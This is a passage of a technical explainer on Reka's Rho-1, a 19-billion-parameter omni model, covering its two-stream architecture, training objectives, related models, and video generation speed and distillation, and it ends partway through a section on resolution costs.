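# Rho-1: Reka's 19-billion-parameter model for text, images, video and robot actions

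## What Reka released in October 2026

Rho-1 is an AI model that takes in and generates text, images and video, and can also output robot movements. Reka, a San Francisco company, released it as a research preview on 5 October 2026. According to Reka's announcement post, *Rho-1* (2026), a single neural network with 19 billion parameters performs all these tasks, and Reka trained it from scratch.

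A single model that, like Rho-1, takes in and produces several kinds of data is usually called an omni model. These kinds include text, images, audio, video and physical signals such as actions, according to NVIDIA's *What Is an Omni-Model?* Reka does not list audio for Rho-1, although its 2024 models accepted it.

Reka published a recorded conversation in which Rho-1 performs several kinds of task. A user asks for an aerial picture of a striped lighthouse, and Rho-1 draws one. On request, it then puts a box around the lighthouse, turns the picture into a clip in which a drone flies closer, and remakes the clip with a snowstorm. The user then asks what changed between the two videos, and Rho-1 answers in text. Reka states that Rho-1 did all of this without another model or outside tools. The company shortened the waiting times for playback. It also chose which session to publish, so the recording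 shows what the model can do but not how often it succeeds. Reka acknowledges weaknesses, including low resolution and long videos that gradually lose their structure.

Reka's Rho-1 is different from two Microsoft models with similar names. Rho-alpha, described in *Advancing AI for the physical world*, controls two-armed robots. The other is a 2024 language model, also named Rho-1, that Microsoft distributes as Rho-Math.

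### Terms of access

Reka offers the preview to interested teams but has set no public price and provides no public download. gen-ai.news' *Reka Releases Rho-1* (2026), which appeared the day after the release, confirms that the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are not public. Without them, nobody outside the company can run the model on their own machines. Outsiders therefore need access from Reka to time the model's video generation, repeat its robot tests or examine its inner workings, and most of the performance figures for Rho-1 come from Reka's own tests.

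These terms appear to have stayed the same up to early December 2026, and Reka does not seem to have published a technical report since the announcement. *Bukan Sekadar Pengguna AI, Founder Asal Indonesia Bangun Teknologi yang Dilirik Global* (Alfianto, 2026) profiled Reka's chief executive, Dani Yogatama, after the entrepreneurs' network Endeavor admitted him in September.

Reka has released other models on more generous terms, including one it also called a "research preview". In March 2025 it used that phrase for a version of Reka Flash 3, a 21-billion-parameter model, and made the model open source the same day (Reka, 2025). It also publishes the weights of its smaller Reka Edge and allows commercial use by businesses with revenue below $1 million a year. So the closed terms for Rho-1 do not follow from a general policy.

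In September 2026, two other developers released robot models with open weights, which anyone can download. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a model with 7 billion parameters, and *Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft family of models with about 5 billion. Both are much smaller than Rho-1 and are built for control, so neither is a substitute for a model that also converses and makes videos. But other laboratories can check their robot results, which they cannot yet do for Rho-1.

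### Basic concepts

A neural network is a long calculation, and its **parameters** are the adjustable numbers in it. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. After many repetitions, the parameters hold what the network has learned. At two bytes each, a common storage format, 19 billion parameters take up about 38 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large data-centre chip.

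Reka trained Rho-1 from scratch, whereas robot models often start with the parameters of an existing model. Bagaria and colleagues built Microsoft's Rho on an existing type of model that reads images and text, and Black Forest Labs derived FLUX 3 Action from its larger FLUX 3 system for video, images and audio. Training from scratch takes more computing, but it lets the developer design the network around all the kinds of data at once.

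A **token** is one unit of a model's input or output. In text, it is a word or a piece of one. For an image, an encoder typically cuts the picture into small patches and converts them into tokens. Each is a list of numbers of the same length as the list for a text token, so the network can process words and patches in one sequence. Every token takes computing time. Reka Edge uses 64 tokens for each tile of an image, according to Reka, while the visual part of Microsoft's Rho can produce 256 to 3,600 for a single picture. Video consists of many pictures, so its token count rises quickly. In Rho-1, robot actions are also tokens, and they share one context window with text and vision. The context window is the stretch of tokens that the model can refer to at one time.

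Most current language models are **transformers**, networks that pass a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. What sets the transformer apart is **attention**, the operation by which one token draws information from others. It works in four steps:

1. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens that this token may refer to, by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high total means a close match.
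3. It converts these totals into weights that add up to one.
4. It adds together the values of those tokens, each in proportion to its weight, and passes the result on.

Rho-1 has two sets of layers, one for understanding and one for generation, which share their attention. When a user asks for a box around the lighthouse, attention can connect the word "lighthouse" with the patches of the picture that contain it. A model that writes text one token at a time stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache and reuses them for each new token instead of recomputing them.

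Rho-1 generates images and videos using a **latent**, a compressed numerical version of an image or clip. It starts from a noisy latent, removes the noise in steps and passes the result to a separate component, the decoder, which turns it into pixels. Most image and video generators work with latents because this takes much less computing than working with pixels. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of some 786,000 numbers, and a few seconds of video contain dozens of such pictures. A common type of encoder reduces that same picture to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with a handful of numbers in each. The compression can lose fine detail such as small lettering.

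Reka wants to replace the **pipeline**, a chain of separate models in which a central model hands jobs to specialists. A pipeline could also have carried out the lighthouse conversation. A language model would have written a description for an image generator, then sent the finished picture to an object detector for the box and to a video generator for the flight. It would have sent the resulting clip to a video editor for the snow, then asked a video-reading model to compare the two clips. Reka objects that each handoff adds delay and that each specialist receives only a narrow request without the full context. The video editor, for example, would receive the clip and an instruction about snow, but not the user's earlier requests unless the central model passed them on.

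A **world model** predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an agent's action. Given a picture of a cup near the edge of a table and a push from the left, it should produce a video of the cup falling. A **robot policy** turns observations and an instruction into a robot's next movements. Microsoft's Rho is a typical example. It takes views from one or more cameras, an instruction in words and the robot's current state, and outputs a short run of future movements. In its initial robot training, Bagaria and colleagues expressed each movement of one arm as ten numbers: three for the shift in position, six for the rotation and one for the gripper. Researchers call this sort of policy a vision-language-action model because it turns images and words into actions.

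A world action model, such as FLUX 3 Action, is a robot policy built on a model that predicts future video. This approach is attractive because recordings of robots at work are scarce and have to be made on purpose, while ordinary video is abundant and also shows how objects move when hands touch them. Black Forest Labs argues that training on images, video and audio gives a model a much broader base than action demonstrations alone, which helps it generalize better. Reka's plans for physical AI are based on a similar expectation.

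### Reka's path to the model

Reka was founded in 2022. Reka (2026) describes its founders as researchers from DeepMind, Meta and Google, and according to Alfianto, Yogatama himself spent six years at Google DeepMind in London. For most of its history, the company made models that could take video as input but produced only text. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Reka team, 2024) introduced three language models that accepted text, images, video and audio. Reka had trained these from scratch too, so it had some experience of building large models without starting from another developer's parameters.

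Reka Flash 3 followed in March 2025, at first as a model for conversation, programming and calling software functions. Three weeks later, Reka (2025) presented its video abilities, such as detecting objects in real time, tracking them over long stretches and searching footage. The training data consisted of millions of hours of licensed video, billions of images and trillions of text tokens. Reka Edge, with 7 billion parameters, also takes text with images or video and replies in text.

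In July 2025 Reka raised $110 million from the chipmaker Nvidia and the data company Snowflake, a modest sum compared with the budgets of the largest AI laboratories. Alfianto puts Reka's valuation at $1 billion.

Reka had no record in generating video until it merged with the video company Moonvalley on 11 June 2026. Mateusz Malinowski and Mikołaj Bińkowski, former Google DeepMind scientists who had contributed to the models that became Google's video generator, Veo, joined Reka's research leadership through the merger. It also brought in a team whose members had worked at companies such as Meta, Runway and the self-driving firm Wayve.

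The merged company announced that it would concentrate on a World Language Action Model. Reka described this as an omni model that would learn from first-person video and other recordings of the physical world, and would realistically simulate actions to plan them. Malinowski gave safety as one reason for the approach, since a robot that can predict the consequences of a movement may be able to avoid a harmful one. In August the company's research arm was still "developing world language action models".

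Rho-1 came out less than four months after the merger. A network of this size takes so long to design and train that some of the work probably began before then. In October Reka called it an "omni-reasoning model", but the functions it advertised (understanding, simulating and acting) are close to those in the June plan. The June plan was also more ambitious than anything in the lighthouse session, where the model makes videos for a user to watch. Planning by simulation would require a robot to generate a possible future, judge it and choose its movement accordingly.

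### The household recordings

First-person video was central to the June plan, and Reka has its own source of it in Claru, its data business, which pays a network of more than 100,000 people to record everyday and working life. Reka assembled RekaDaily-10k from the household part of that network. It is a public collection of 10,865 hours of video that people shot in their own homes with head-mounted phones. They fold laundry, unload groceries, wash dishes and change light bulbs without a script, so hands leave the picture and tasks stop halfway. Reka considers this an advantage because a robot in a real home would encounter the same disorder.

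RekaDaily-10k comes in two versions, both complete since 16 September 2026. One contains the raw footage. The other contains 10,200 hours that Reka cut into about 6.4 million clips, each with an automatically generated description and sample questions and answers. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use, so the collection is far more open than Rho-1.

Reka has not confirmed that these recordings trained Rho-1, but the circumstantial evidence is fairly good. Reka says it built Claru partly to meet its "own requirements for scale and quality", and it names omni world models among the systems that need such footage. However, its post about the collection never mentions Rho-1, and Reka may have other projects that use the same data.

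Even if Reka did use the recordings, they could account for only part of what Rho-1 does. The clips come with descriptions, activity labels and technical details, and about 3,000 hours of the raw footage include readings from the phone's motion sensors, but none of this specifies how a robot should move its joints or close its gripper. An earlier Reka collection from June 2026, RekaCS2-10k, labels the action in every frame, but these are the actions of people playing the video game Counter-Strike 2. Rho-1 must also have learned from recordings of robots to output movements for a robot arm. Reka noted at the time of the merger that Claru supplies those too.

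## How one network handles text, images and video

A diagram in Reka's announcement post shows Rho-1 as two stacks of layers, the understanding stream and the generation stream, with the same number of blocks in each. A block, the repeating unit of a transformer, is an attention operation followed by further calculations on each token. Shared attention joins the two streams in every block. Reka gives little detail about how these parts work, but several published models have almost the same layout, and they show how such a network can turn a request for a lighthouse into a picture.

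### From prompt to pixels

The user's request enters the understanding stream as text tokens. The stream ends in the text head, a final layer that gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software selects one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again to get the next one. In the recorded session, Rho-1 uses this process to generate some reasoning about the composition and a "shot plan" before it draws anything. The shot plan describes the intended picture more fully than the user did.

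Such a plan can improve the result considerably. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Context Unrolling in Omni Models*, measured the effect on Omni, a model for text, images, video and 3D geometry. On GenEval 2, which tests how closely pictures follow their prompts, Omni scored 29 when it drew directly and 44 when it first wrote a description of about 250 tokens. It scored 52 with descriptions from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the plan can come from a different model than the one that draws.

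The generation stream then makes the picture from noisy latents, which start as a grid of random numbers. As the grid passes through the blocks, shared attention lets each cell draw information from the request, the reasoning and the plan. For example, a cell in the middle of the tower can pick up the detail that the tower is red-and-white striped. At the end of the stream, the diffusion head predicts the change that would turn the noisy grid into a finished latent. The software applies part of that change and repeats the process, eight times in the distilled version of the model. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

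Reka does not explain how Rho-1 switches from writing to drawing. *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes one method, used in an early model that did both. When the model generates a token that marks the beginning of an image, the software adds a block of pure noise to the sequence and starts denoising it. Each new version overwrites the previous one. After the last step, the software adds a token that marks the end of the image, and the model goes back to writing text. Rho-1 may well use a similar method.

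Rho-1 needs access to the finished picture for the next request, which in the recording was to put a box around the lighthouse. The diagram shows images and videos entering the understanding stream as visual tokens. It also lists boxes, reasoning and answers as outputs of the text head, so Rho-1 probably writes a box as a set of coordinates. If so, this task does not need the generation stream.

*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complex arrangement in BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance. BAGEL keeps every finished image as two sets of tokens. One set comes from an encoder for recognizing what a picture contains, and the other consists of the clean latents, which preserve fine detail. Answering a question about the lighthouse mainly requires the first set, while an edit that must leave the lighthouse unchanged also benefits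 from the second. Reka's diagram does not show whether Rho-1 keeps both.

### What the streams share

Each stream has its own parameters for computing queries, keys and values, and its own layers for processing the result. Choudhary, in *The Multimodal Mind*, an essay that argues for this type of model, writes the calculation for a token *i* in simplified form:

$$q_i = W^Q_{m_i} x_i, \qquad k_i = W^K_{m_i} x_i, \qquad v_i = W^V_{m_i} x_i$$

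$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad y_i = \mathrm{FFN}_{m_i}\!\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers for token $i$, and $m_i$ is the token's type, which in Rho-1 would decide its stream. The matrices $W$ and the feed-forward layers, FFN, are indexed by $m_i$ because each stream has its own. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are not, since the network computes them afresh for every input, with $j$ running over the tokens of both streams. The length of a key is $d$, and softmax makes the weights add up to one.

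A token's type determines its path through the network. In the "mixture of experts" design used in many language models, by contrast, a small trained component called the router selects the layers for each token.

A text token can use only the tokens before it, since later ones do not exist yet when the model writes. The patches of an image have no such order, so models of this kind usually let each patch use all the others in the same image. Zhou and colleagues found that their model generated worse images when each patch could use only earlier patches.

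In NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), the closest published relative of Rho-1, the unfinished image can attend to the text, but not the reverse. Because the text tokens take in nothing from the noisy latents, their keys and values stay the same at every denoising step, so the network can compute them once and reuse them.

### Why Reka calls the KV cache the state

Rho-1 keeps these keys and values in its KV cache, which Reka's diagram labels "State". Reka describes text, boxes, images and video as "all tokens read from and written into one state". If, in the fifth minute of a conversation, the user asks for a snowstorm, the network can therefore use the first request, the first picture and everything since, as long as they fit in the context window.

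While BAGEL generates an image, its sequence contains noisy latents, and clean latents replace them once the image is complete. Its cache stores keys and values only for the clean latents and the recognition tokens. *Visual-Aware CoT* (2025), which builds on BAGEL, adds each generated image to the sequence so that the model can check it against the request and correct it.

The word "state" may suggest more than a KV cache contains. The cache has no separate map that records the lighthouse's position. It also adds no information to the sequence of tokens, because the network could recompute the same keys and values from them. Rho-1 differs from a chatbot that remembers only text because its sequence includes the pictures and clips themselves. Whether this is enough to keep a scene consistent would need testing.

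Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* explains that a standard transformer has to read its cache for every new token, and the cache grows with the context, so longer contexts take more memory and time. For example, the published dimensions of the 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 include 36 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token. Each token therefore needs about 74,000 numbers, or 147 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A 512-by-512-pixel picture takes up 256 tokens, whose keys and values would fill 38 megabytes. Five seconds of video at the same size and 24 frames per second would fill about 1.1 gigabytes.

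Rho-1 has different dimensions, which Reka has not published, but a conversation with several clips could easily need gigabytes of cache in a conventional design of this size. Some developers reduce the memory needed by using attention in only a few layers. Soket AI's language model uses it in 6 of its 52 layers and needs only about 0.26 gigabytes for 64,000 tokens. Reka's diagram shows attention in every block, which suggests that Rho-1 needs more memory unless Reka compresses the cache in some other way.

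### Two training objectives

A network with two heads needs a measure of error, or loss, for each. For text, the standard one is the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

The symbol $p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$ is the probability that the network, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the correct token $y_i$ given all the previous ones. A token adds about 0.7 to the loss if this probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training lowers the total loss, so the network gradually assigns higher probabilities to the correct tokens.

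This does not work directly for latents, which consist of continuous numbers instead of items from a fixed vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a denoising loss for images. They take the latent of a real image, $x_0$, and mix it with random noise, $\epsilon$, to get a noisy version, $x_t$. The network receives $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the context $c$, such as a caption, and has to estimate the noise:

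$$L_{\text{denoise}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

The loss is the average squared difference between the true noise and the estimate.

Many newer models, including BAGEL and Cosmos 3, use flow matching instead. In a common form called rectified flow, the noisy version lies on a straight line between the image and the noise, and the network has to predict the direction along that line:

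$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|(x_0 - \epsilon) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

Suppose one number in the clean latent is 0.8 and the noise for it is −0.4. Halfway along the line, at $t = 0.5$, the network receives 0.2. The correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2, and adding half of that to 0.2 gives 0.8. In practice, the network cannot predict the endpoint this exactly. At high noise levels, many different lighthouses could have produced the same input, and the best prediction is an average of them. A single large step would therefore produce a blur, so these models usually take several smaller ones.

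To train both abilities together, Zhou and colleagues added the two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{image}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the image loss. The two losses have different scales, so without $\lambda$ one of them could dominate the training.

Reka does not appear to have published the losses it used for Rho-1. The labels on the two heads fit this combination well, since the text head "predicts the next token" and the diffusion head predicts a way back to the clean image. The second label sounds slightly more like flow matching than noise prediction, but it is too vague to show which one Reka used.

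### Published precedents

Rho-1's layout developed over several years at other laboratories. In early 2024, the most prominent published way to make one model generate both text and images was to turn the images into discrete tokens, as in Meta's Chameleon. An encoder replaces each part of the picture with the nearest entry in a fixed list, and a language model predicts these entries one after another, as if they were words. This is simple because text and images share one objective and one kind of software. But the encoding loses detail, and generating a picture of a thousand tokens takes a thousand predictions in a row.

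Transfusion kept the latents continuous and trained one transformer with the combined loss. Zhou and colleagues compared it with Chameleon's method under closely matched conditions, with image encoders that differed only in the step that makes tokens discrete. Transfusion matched that method's image generation with less than a third of the computing, its image descriptions with 22%, and its plain-text results with about 50 to 60%. This is good evidence for continuous latents in models of up to 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Discrete tokens have remained competitive in some areas, though. In an image-editing comparison by Yang and colleagues, Emu3.5, which generates images as discrete tokens, scored 7.59, and the diffusion-based Qwen-Image-Edit scored 7.54.

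Transfusion used nearly all its parameters for both words and image patches. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (2024) introduced separate parameters for each kind of data, with attention across all of them, and Rho-1 has the same separation. Its experiments covered discrete images, as in Chameleon, and continuous ones, as in Transfusion, and added speech as a third kind of data.

According to Choudhary, the reason for the separation is that video frames and motor commands have very different statistics, and a network that uses the same layers for both handles each less well. Deng and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters before building BAGEL. They compared three versions that used the same amount of computing: one with the same parameters for all tokens, one with separate feed-forward layers for image generation, and one with a complete second set of parameters.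 The fully separate version reached the lowest loss, and its lead was largest in image generation.

The separate version has about twice as many parameters as the version that shares everything, so some of its advantage over the shared version may come from the extra capacity. Capacity explains less of its lead over the version with separate feed-forward layers, because that version is also about twice the size of the shared one. Deng and colleagues claim the finding only for the small scale they tested.

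BAGEL uses this layout for text and images, and was trained partly on video. In 2026, Omni extended BAGEL's approach to video and 3D geometry, and Cosmos 3 covered text, images, video, audio and robot actions. NVIDIA released Cosmos 3 in June, four months before Rho-1, and made the weights public. It comes in versions with 16 and 64 billion parameters.

| Model | Size | Starting point | Parameters for text and for image generation | Described by |
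|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfusion (2024) | 7 billion | From scratch | Mostly the same | Zhou and colleagues |
| BAGEL (2025) | 14 billion | An existing language model | Separate | Deng and colleagues |
| Cosmos 3 Nano (2026) | 16 billion | An existing model for images and text | Separate | *Cosmos 3* |
| Rho-1 (2026) | 19 billion | From scratch | Separate | Reka |

The two-stream layout was well established by October 2026, and at least one earlier model had combined it with video and robot actions. The clearest difference from BAGEL and Cosmos 3 is that Reka trained Rho-1 from scratch. The developers of the other two started both streams from copies of an existing model, so their networks could handle language before they learned to generate images.

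### Differences from pipelines and from models that only write text

Rho-1's shot plan looks very much like the prompt that a pipeline's language model would write for an image generator. But in every block of a two-stream model, the image-making part also uses the user's original words, the reasoning and all earlier images.

Some models fall in between. One type connects a language model to a separate diffusion model through a small adapter. The language model produces a limited number of latent tokens, which the diffusion model turns into a picture. According to Deng and colleagues, such models learn quickly from little data and can score well on standard tests, but the narrow connection can lose information, especially in long conversations. InternVL-U, a 4-billion-parameter model described in *G²TR* (2026), also adds a specialized image generator to an existing language model, but the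 two parts share a context.

A viewer cannot tell from the recorded session whether Rho-1 is a single network, because a well-made pipeline could produce similar pictures and answers. Reka says Rho-1 uses "no tool call and no second model", and there is no particular reason to doubt this, since other laboratories have built and released networks of the same type.

An "omni model" does not necessarily generate more than one kind of data. NVIDIA writes only that such models do so "in many cases", and its own *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B A3B Reasoning BF16* accepts video, audio, images and text but outputs only text. It could describe the lighthouse and perhaps locate it, but it would need another model to draw it. It has a counterpart to the understanding stream in Rho-1's diagram, but no generation stream.

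### In what sense is it one network?

Reka describes Rho-1 as "a single neural network". That description easily fits Transfusion, because nearly all its parameters process both words and image patches. In the two-stream layout, words and noisy latents pass through separate layers. The streams share only the attention operation, which has no parameters of its own. Choudhary calls it "the wire that makes this one model", but attention could also connect two separate networks.

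The streams can reasonably be counted as two networks, because the understanding stream can work alone and developers can train the two at different times. When Cosmos 3 generates text, the parameters of its other stream stay inactive, and it behaves like an ordinary model that reads images and writes text. Choudhary recommends training the streams at different times, with the earlier parts frozen while a new one learns, partly so that training on a harder task does not damage the model's existing abilities.

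The generation stream, however, cannot work without the understanding stream, which is the strongest reason to call Rho-1 one network. In every block it uses keys and values from the understanding stream, and its parameters fit the particular numbers that stream produces. If a developer swapped in a different language model, even a better one, the new keys would not match the old queries, and the pictures would be incoherent until the developer retrained the network. In a pipeline, the parts communicate through ordinary text and images, so a developer can replace one generator with another without changing the rest.

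Reka also argues that "the whole system can be optimized end-to-end". Shared attention makes this largely possible. When the generation stream makes an error, training can trace the error back through attention and adjust the understanding stream too, unless the developer has frozen that stream. One possible exception is the decoder. BAGEL and Cosmos 3 both use an image encoder and decoder from an earlier model and leave them unchanged during training. If Rho-1 does the same, training won't optimize them.

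The second limit is that, in ordinary training, errors in an image don't teach the model to write a better shot plan. The text before the image is part of the training example, so an error can change how the network represents those words, but not which words it would have written itself. Teaching the model to write more useful plans would require another method, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards plans that lead to good pictures. Developers can also use that method with a pipeline.

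"A single neural network" is therefore a fair description if it means one connected calculation, with one sequence and one cache, that a developer can train as a whole. But the model does not use the same parameters to understand lighthouses and to draw them. The two streams can share what they learn only through attention or joint training, and how much each ability helps the other has to be tested.

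### What Reka has not disclosed

Reka does not appear to have published several details that would make the design easier to judge:

- **How the 19 billion parameters divide between the streams.** An equal split, as in BAGEL, would give each at most 9.5 billion. But the streams need only the same number of blocks and keys of the same length, so one could have much wider layers than the other. The split matters for cost, because each token passes through only one stream.
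- **Which tokens can refer to which.** Reka's diagram shows shared attention without any directions, so it is unclear whether Rho-1 has the one-way traffic of Cosmos 3.
- **How Reka trained the streams.** It could have trained both together from the beginning or one after the other. The balance between the two losses is also unknown.
- **Where the image encoder and decoder come from.** "Trained from scratch" may include them, or it may refer only to the two streams.
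- **How Rho-1 encodes actions.** The diagram has no label for the action tokens. Cosmos 3 represents a movement as a list of continuous numbers and generates it by denoising, in the same stream as video. Another common method divides each movement into numbered steps, which a text head can predict like words. The first method avoids rounding the movements, while the second needs no additional head.

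## How Rho-1 makes video, how fast and at what resolution

Rho-1's generation stream makes a clip much as it makes a picture, but the latent covers several seconds of video at once. Reka says the base model uses 99 denoising steps, while a distilled version uses eight and returns a 5.3-second clip in about one second. The low resolution of the frames, 672 by 384 pixels, probably explains much of the speed.

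### Denoising a clip

At each denoising step, the network predicts the direction from the noisy latent towards a clean clip, and the software moves the latent a short way in that direction. If Rho-1 uses flow matching, one step looks like this:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t \; v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

The noise level $t$ falls from 1 to 0 in steps of size $\Delta t$. Each step covers about 1% of that range when there are 99 equal steps, and 12.5% when there are eight.

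Small steps avoid the blur of a single large one because the network can correct its prediction along the way. If the lighthouse could equally well be on the left or the right, the first prediction shows a faint tower in both places. After a small step, the latent is slightly closer to one of the two versions, depending on the starting noise. The next prediction shows that tower more clearly, and eventually only one remains. Early steps mostly settle the layout and camera movement, while later ones add detail such as the edges of the stripes.

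Many models also use classifier-free guidance, which makes the result follow the prompt more closely. The network makes one prediction with the prompt, $v_{\text{prompt}}$, and another with a "negative prompt", $v_{\text{neg}}$, which describes what the clip should avoid. The software then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde v = v_{\text{neg}} + w\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{neg}}), \qquad w > 1$$

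This doubles the work, since each update of the latent takes two passes through the network. Reka's *Real-Time Video Generation*, a post about an earlier 30-billion-parameter video model, reports a total of more than 100 passes per segment of video. Rho-1's 99 steps may also include guidance passes.

### How distillation gets from 99 steps to eight

Distillation trains a faster model, the student, to imitate the original model, the teacher. The student usually starts as a copy of the teacher and learns to do in one step what the teacher does in several. In the simplest kind of sampling, the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the teacher's result, so the student can learn to produce that result instead of averaging over every video that fits the prompt. The training usually also builds in the effect of guidance, so the student doesn't need the extra passes that guidance requires.

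*Four Steps Instead of Thirty-Two* (Maier, 2026) divides the methods into two broad families. In one, the student learns to follow the teacher's path from noise to clip. This preserves the variety of the teacher's output, but a student that takes only a few large steps cannot follow the path exactly, so its videos can lose sharpness. In the other, the student's clips only have to resemble the kind the teacher produces. The results are usually sharper, but the student can settle on a narrow range of convincing clips, so ten requests for a lighthouse might produce ten similar compositions.

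Researchers are still working on both problems. Maier describes AnyFlow 2.0, a method NVIDIA researchers published on 3 December 2026 for cutting 32 steps to four while keeping more variety. *Stream-R1*, which addresses quality in models that generate video continuously, argues that the usual training limits the student model by treating the teacher's guidance as equally reliable for every frame and pixel.

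Reka distilled its 30-billion-parameter model with FastGen, an NVIDIA toolkit that covers several of these methods. It measured an 11.8-fold speed-up and found "no major degradation" in blind comparisons by human viewers. That is encouraging for Rho-1, but it is Reka's own test of a different model. The viewers also judged quality, and a loss of variety is hard to notice without generating many clips from the same prompt. Reka does not appear to have published a comparison of the base and distilled versions of Rho-1.

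A developer can also speed up a model by reusing intermediate results from one step to the next, which requires no retraining. LMSYS's *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* tested this on MiniMax H3, an open model for video with sound. Cautious reuse cut the time for a 5-second clip from 39.7 to 28.0 seconds, and the new clips scored 0.90 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. More aggressive reuse took 18.1 seconds and scored 0.80. A lower score means the video differs more from the original, not necessarily that it is worse. Both speedups are far smaller than the 11.8 times that Reka got from distillation.

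### What Reka's speed figures mean

For the base version, Reka reports a median speed of 0.79 times real time. This phrase can mean two things:

- The time needed is 0.79 times the length of the video. A 5.3-second clip then takes about 4.2 seconds, and the model keeps ahead of the viewer.
- The model produces 0.79 seconds of video per second. The same clip then takes about 6.7 seconds, and a minute of video takes 76.

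Both conventions are in use. vLLM (2026), a post from an open-source project for running AI models, uses both for the same test, in which a clip of about 5.2 seconds took 4.6 seconds to make. It gives a "real-time factor" of 0.889 and a speed of 1.125 "x real time". By that usage, 0.79 times real time would mean that video takes longer to make than to play.

However, Reka also reports a stream that starts in about six seconds, which makes 4.2 seconds seem somewhat more likely, though these figures alone aren't conclusive. If the base version produces the stream and has to finish one clip before playback starts, 4.2 seconds leaves almost two seconds for the text that Rho-1 writes first, whereas 6.7 seconds is already too long. Generation also has to keep up with playback, or the stream will stall.

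On either reading, distillation cuts the number of steps by more than it cuts the time. The steps fall by a factor of about 12, from 99 to eight, but the time falls by a factor of only about four or seven, from 4.2 or 6.7 seconds to one. If Reka used the same hardware for both versions, roughly half a second or more of the distilled version's one second must go to work other than denoising, such as turning the latent into pixels. This would not be unusual. When vLLM timed a distilled version of MiniMax H3 on a 10-second clip, about three of the 8.6 seconds went to decoding, moving data and writing the video file.

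Reka does not appear to have stated which hardware it used, and gen-ai.news repeats the one-second figure without naming any. Hardware can greatly affect generation time. ComfyUI Wiki's *FastH3 Preview v1* (2026) reports that the same distilled model needs 47.2 seconds to generate a 15-second clip on one NVIDIA B200 chip, but 15.5 seconds on eight. Rho-1's one-second result would therefore be much more impressive on one chip than on eight.

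### Why a fast generator can respond slowly

Three measures of speed are easy to confuse. Throughput is the amount of video a model produces per second of computing. The delay before the first frame is the time from the request until the viewer sees any video. Response time is how long a new instruction takes to show up in a video that is already playing.

The distilled version of Rho-1 generates about 5.3 seconds of video per second. If it works like most video diffusion models, though, it cannot show the first frame until it has nearly finished the whole clip. In such a model, every frame uses information from every other frame, including later ones. *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, 2025) points out that generating a single frame therefore requires processing the entire video. For the same reason, the clip cannot reflect instructions the user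 gives after generation starts.

Suppose a player shows 5.3-second clips one after another, and the model starts making each new clip one second before the current one ends. A user asks for snow just after the model has started on the next clip. The model cannot use this instruction until it starts the following clip, 5.3 seconds later. That clip takes a second to make, so the snow appears 6.3 seconds after the request.

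A much slower model might make half-second segments in 0.45 seconds each. Its throughput would be only about 1.1, but the longest wait for the snow would be 0.95 seconds.

The player could avoid most of the delay by discarding video it has not yet shown. It would generate a new clip starting from the frame due on screen one second from now, so the snow could begin after about a second. This wastes computation, and the system has to be designed for it.

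In the recorded session, Rho-1 wrote some reasoning and a shot plan before making each video, which may add a further delay. At 100 tokens per second, a 250-token plan would take 2.5 seconds. Reka's one-second figure may not include this time, which would help explain why a stream takes about six seconds to start.

### Changing a stream while it runs

Reka's earlier 30-billion-parameter model, which is in closed beta, can accept new instructions while it streams video. It makes the video in segments, each starting from the last frame of the one before. A new instruction affects the segments the model has not made yet, so the picture changes without a break. In Reka's example, the stream begins with a dark sea under the stars. The user then asks for the sky to lighten near the horizon, and later for the sun to rise.

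A separate layer of software schedules the segments, passes on the last frame and accepts instructions while the model is busy. Reka built it on vLLM's software for generating video and designed it to support the planned World Language Action Model too, so Rho-1 probably uses the same system.

When a segment starts from only the last frame of the previous one, movement can change abruptly at the join, because a single frame shows where a gull is but not which way it is flying or how fast. Errors in that frame also carry over into the new segment, which is one cause of drift in long videos. Rho-1 could do better in principle, since its KV cache can hold earlier clips as well as the last frame.

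Other developers make the model itself generate video in order, so that each group of frames depends only on earlier ones. Krea used a technique called Self-Forcing to turn an existing 14-billion-parameter model into one of this kind. It takes four denoising steps and produces 11 frames per second on one B200, less than half the speed needed for real-time playback at 24 frames per second. The first frames can arrive after one second, and users can change the prompt as the video plays. Krea's model has a far lower throughput than Reka reports for Rho-1, but it may well start sooner. *Helios*, another 14-billion-parameter model, reaches 19.5 frames per second on a single H100, an older chip.

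Reka expects people to be able to steer Rho-1 with "real-time controls" and get an interactive simulation. For that use, response time matters more than how long the model takes to finish a clip, but Reka does not appear to have published a response time.

### Why higher resolution costs so much

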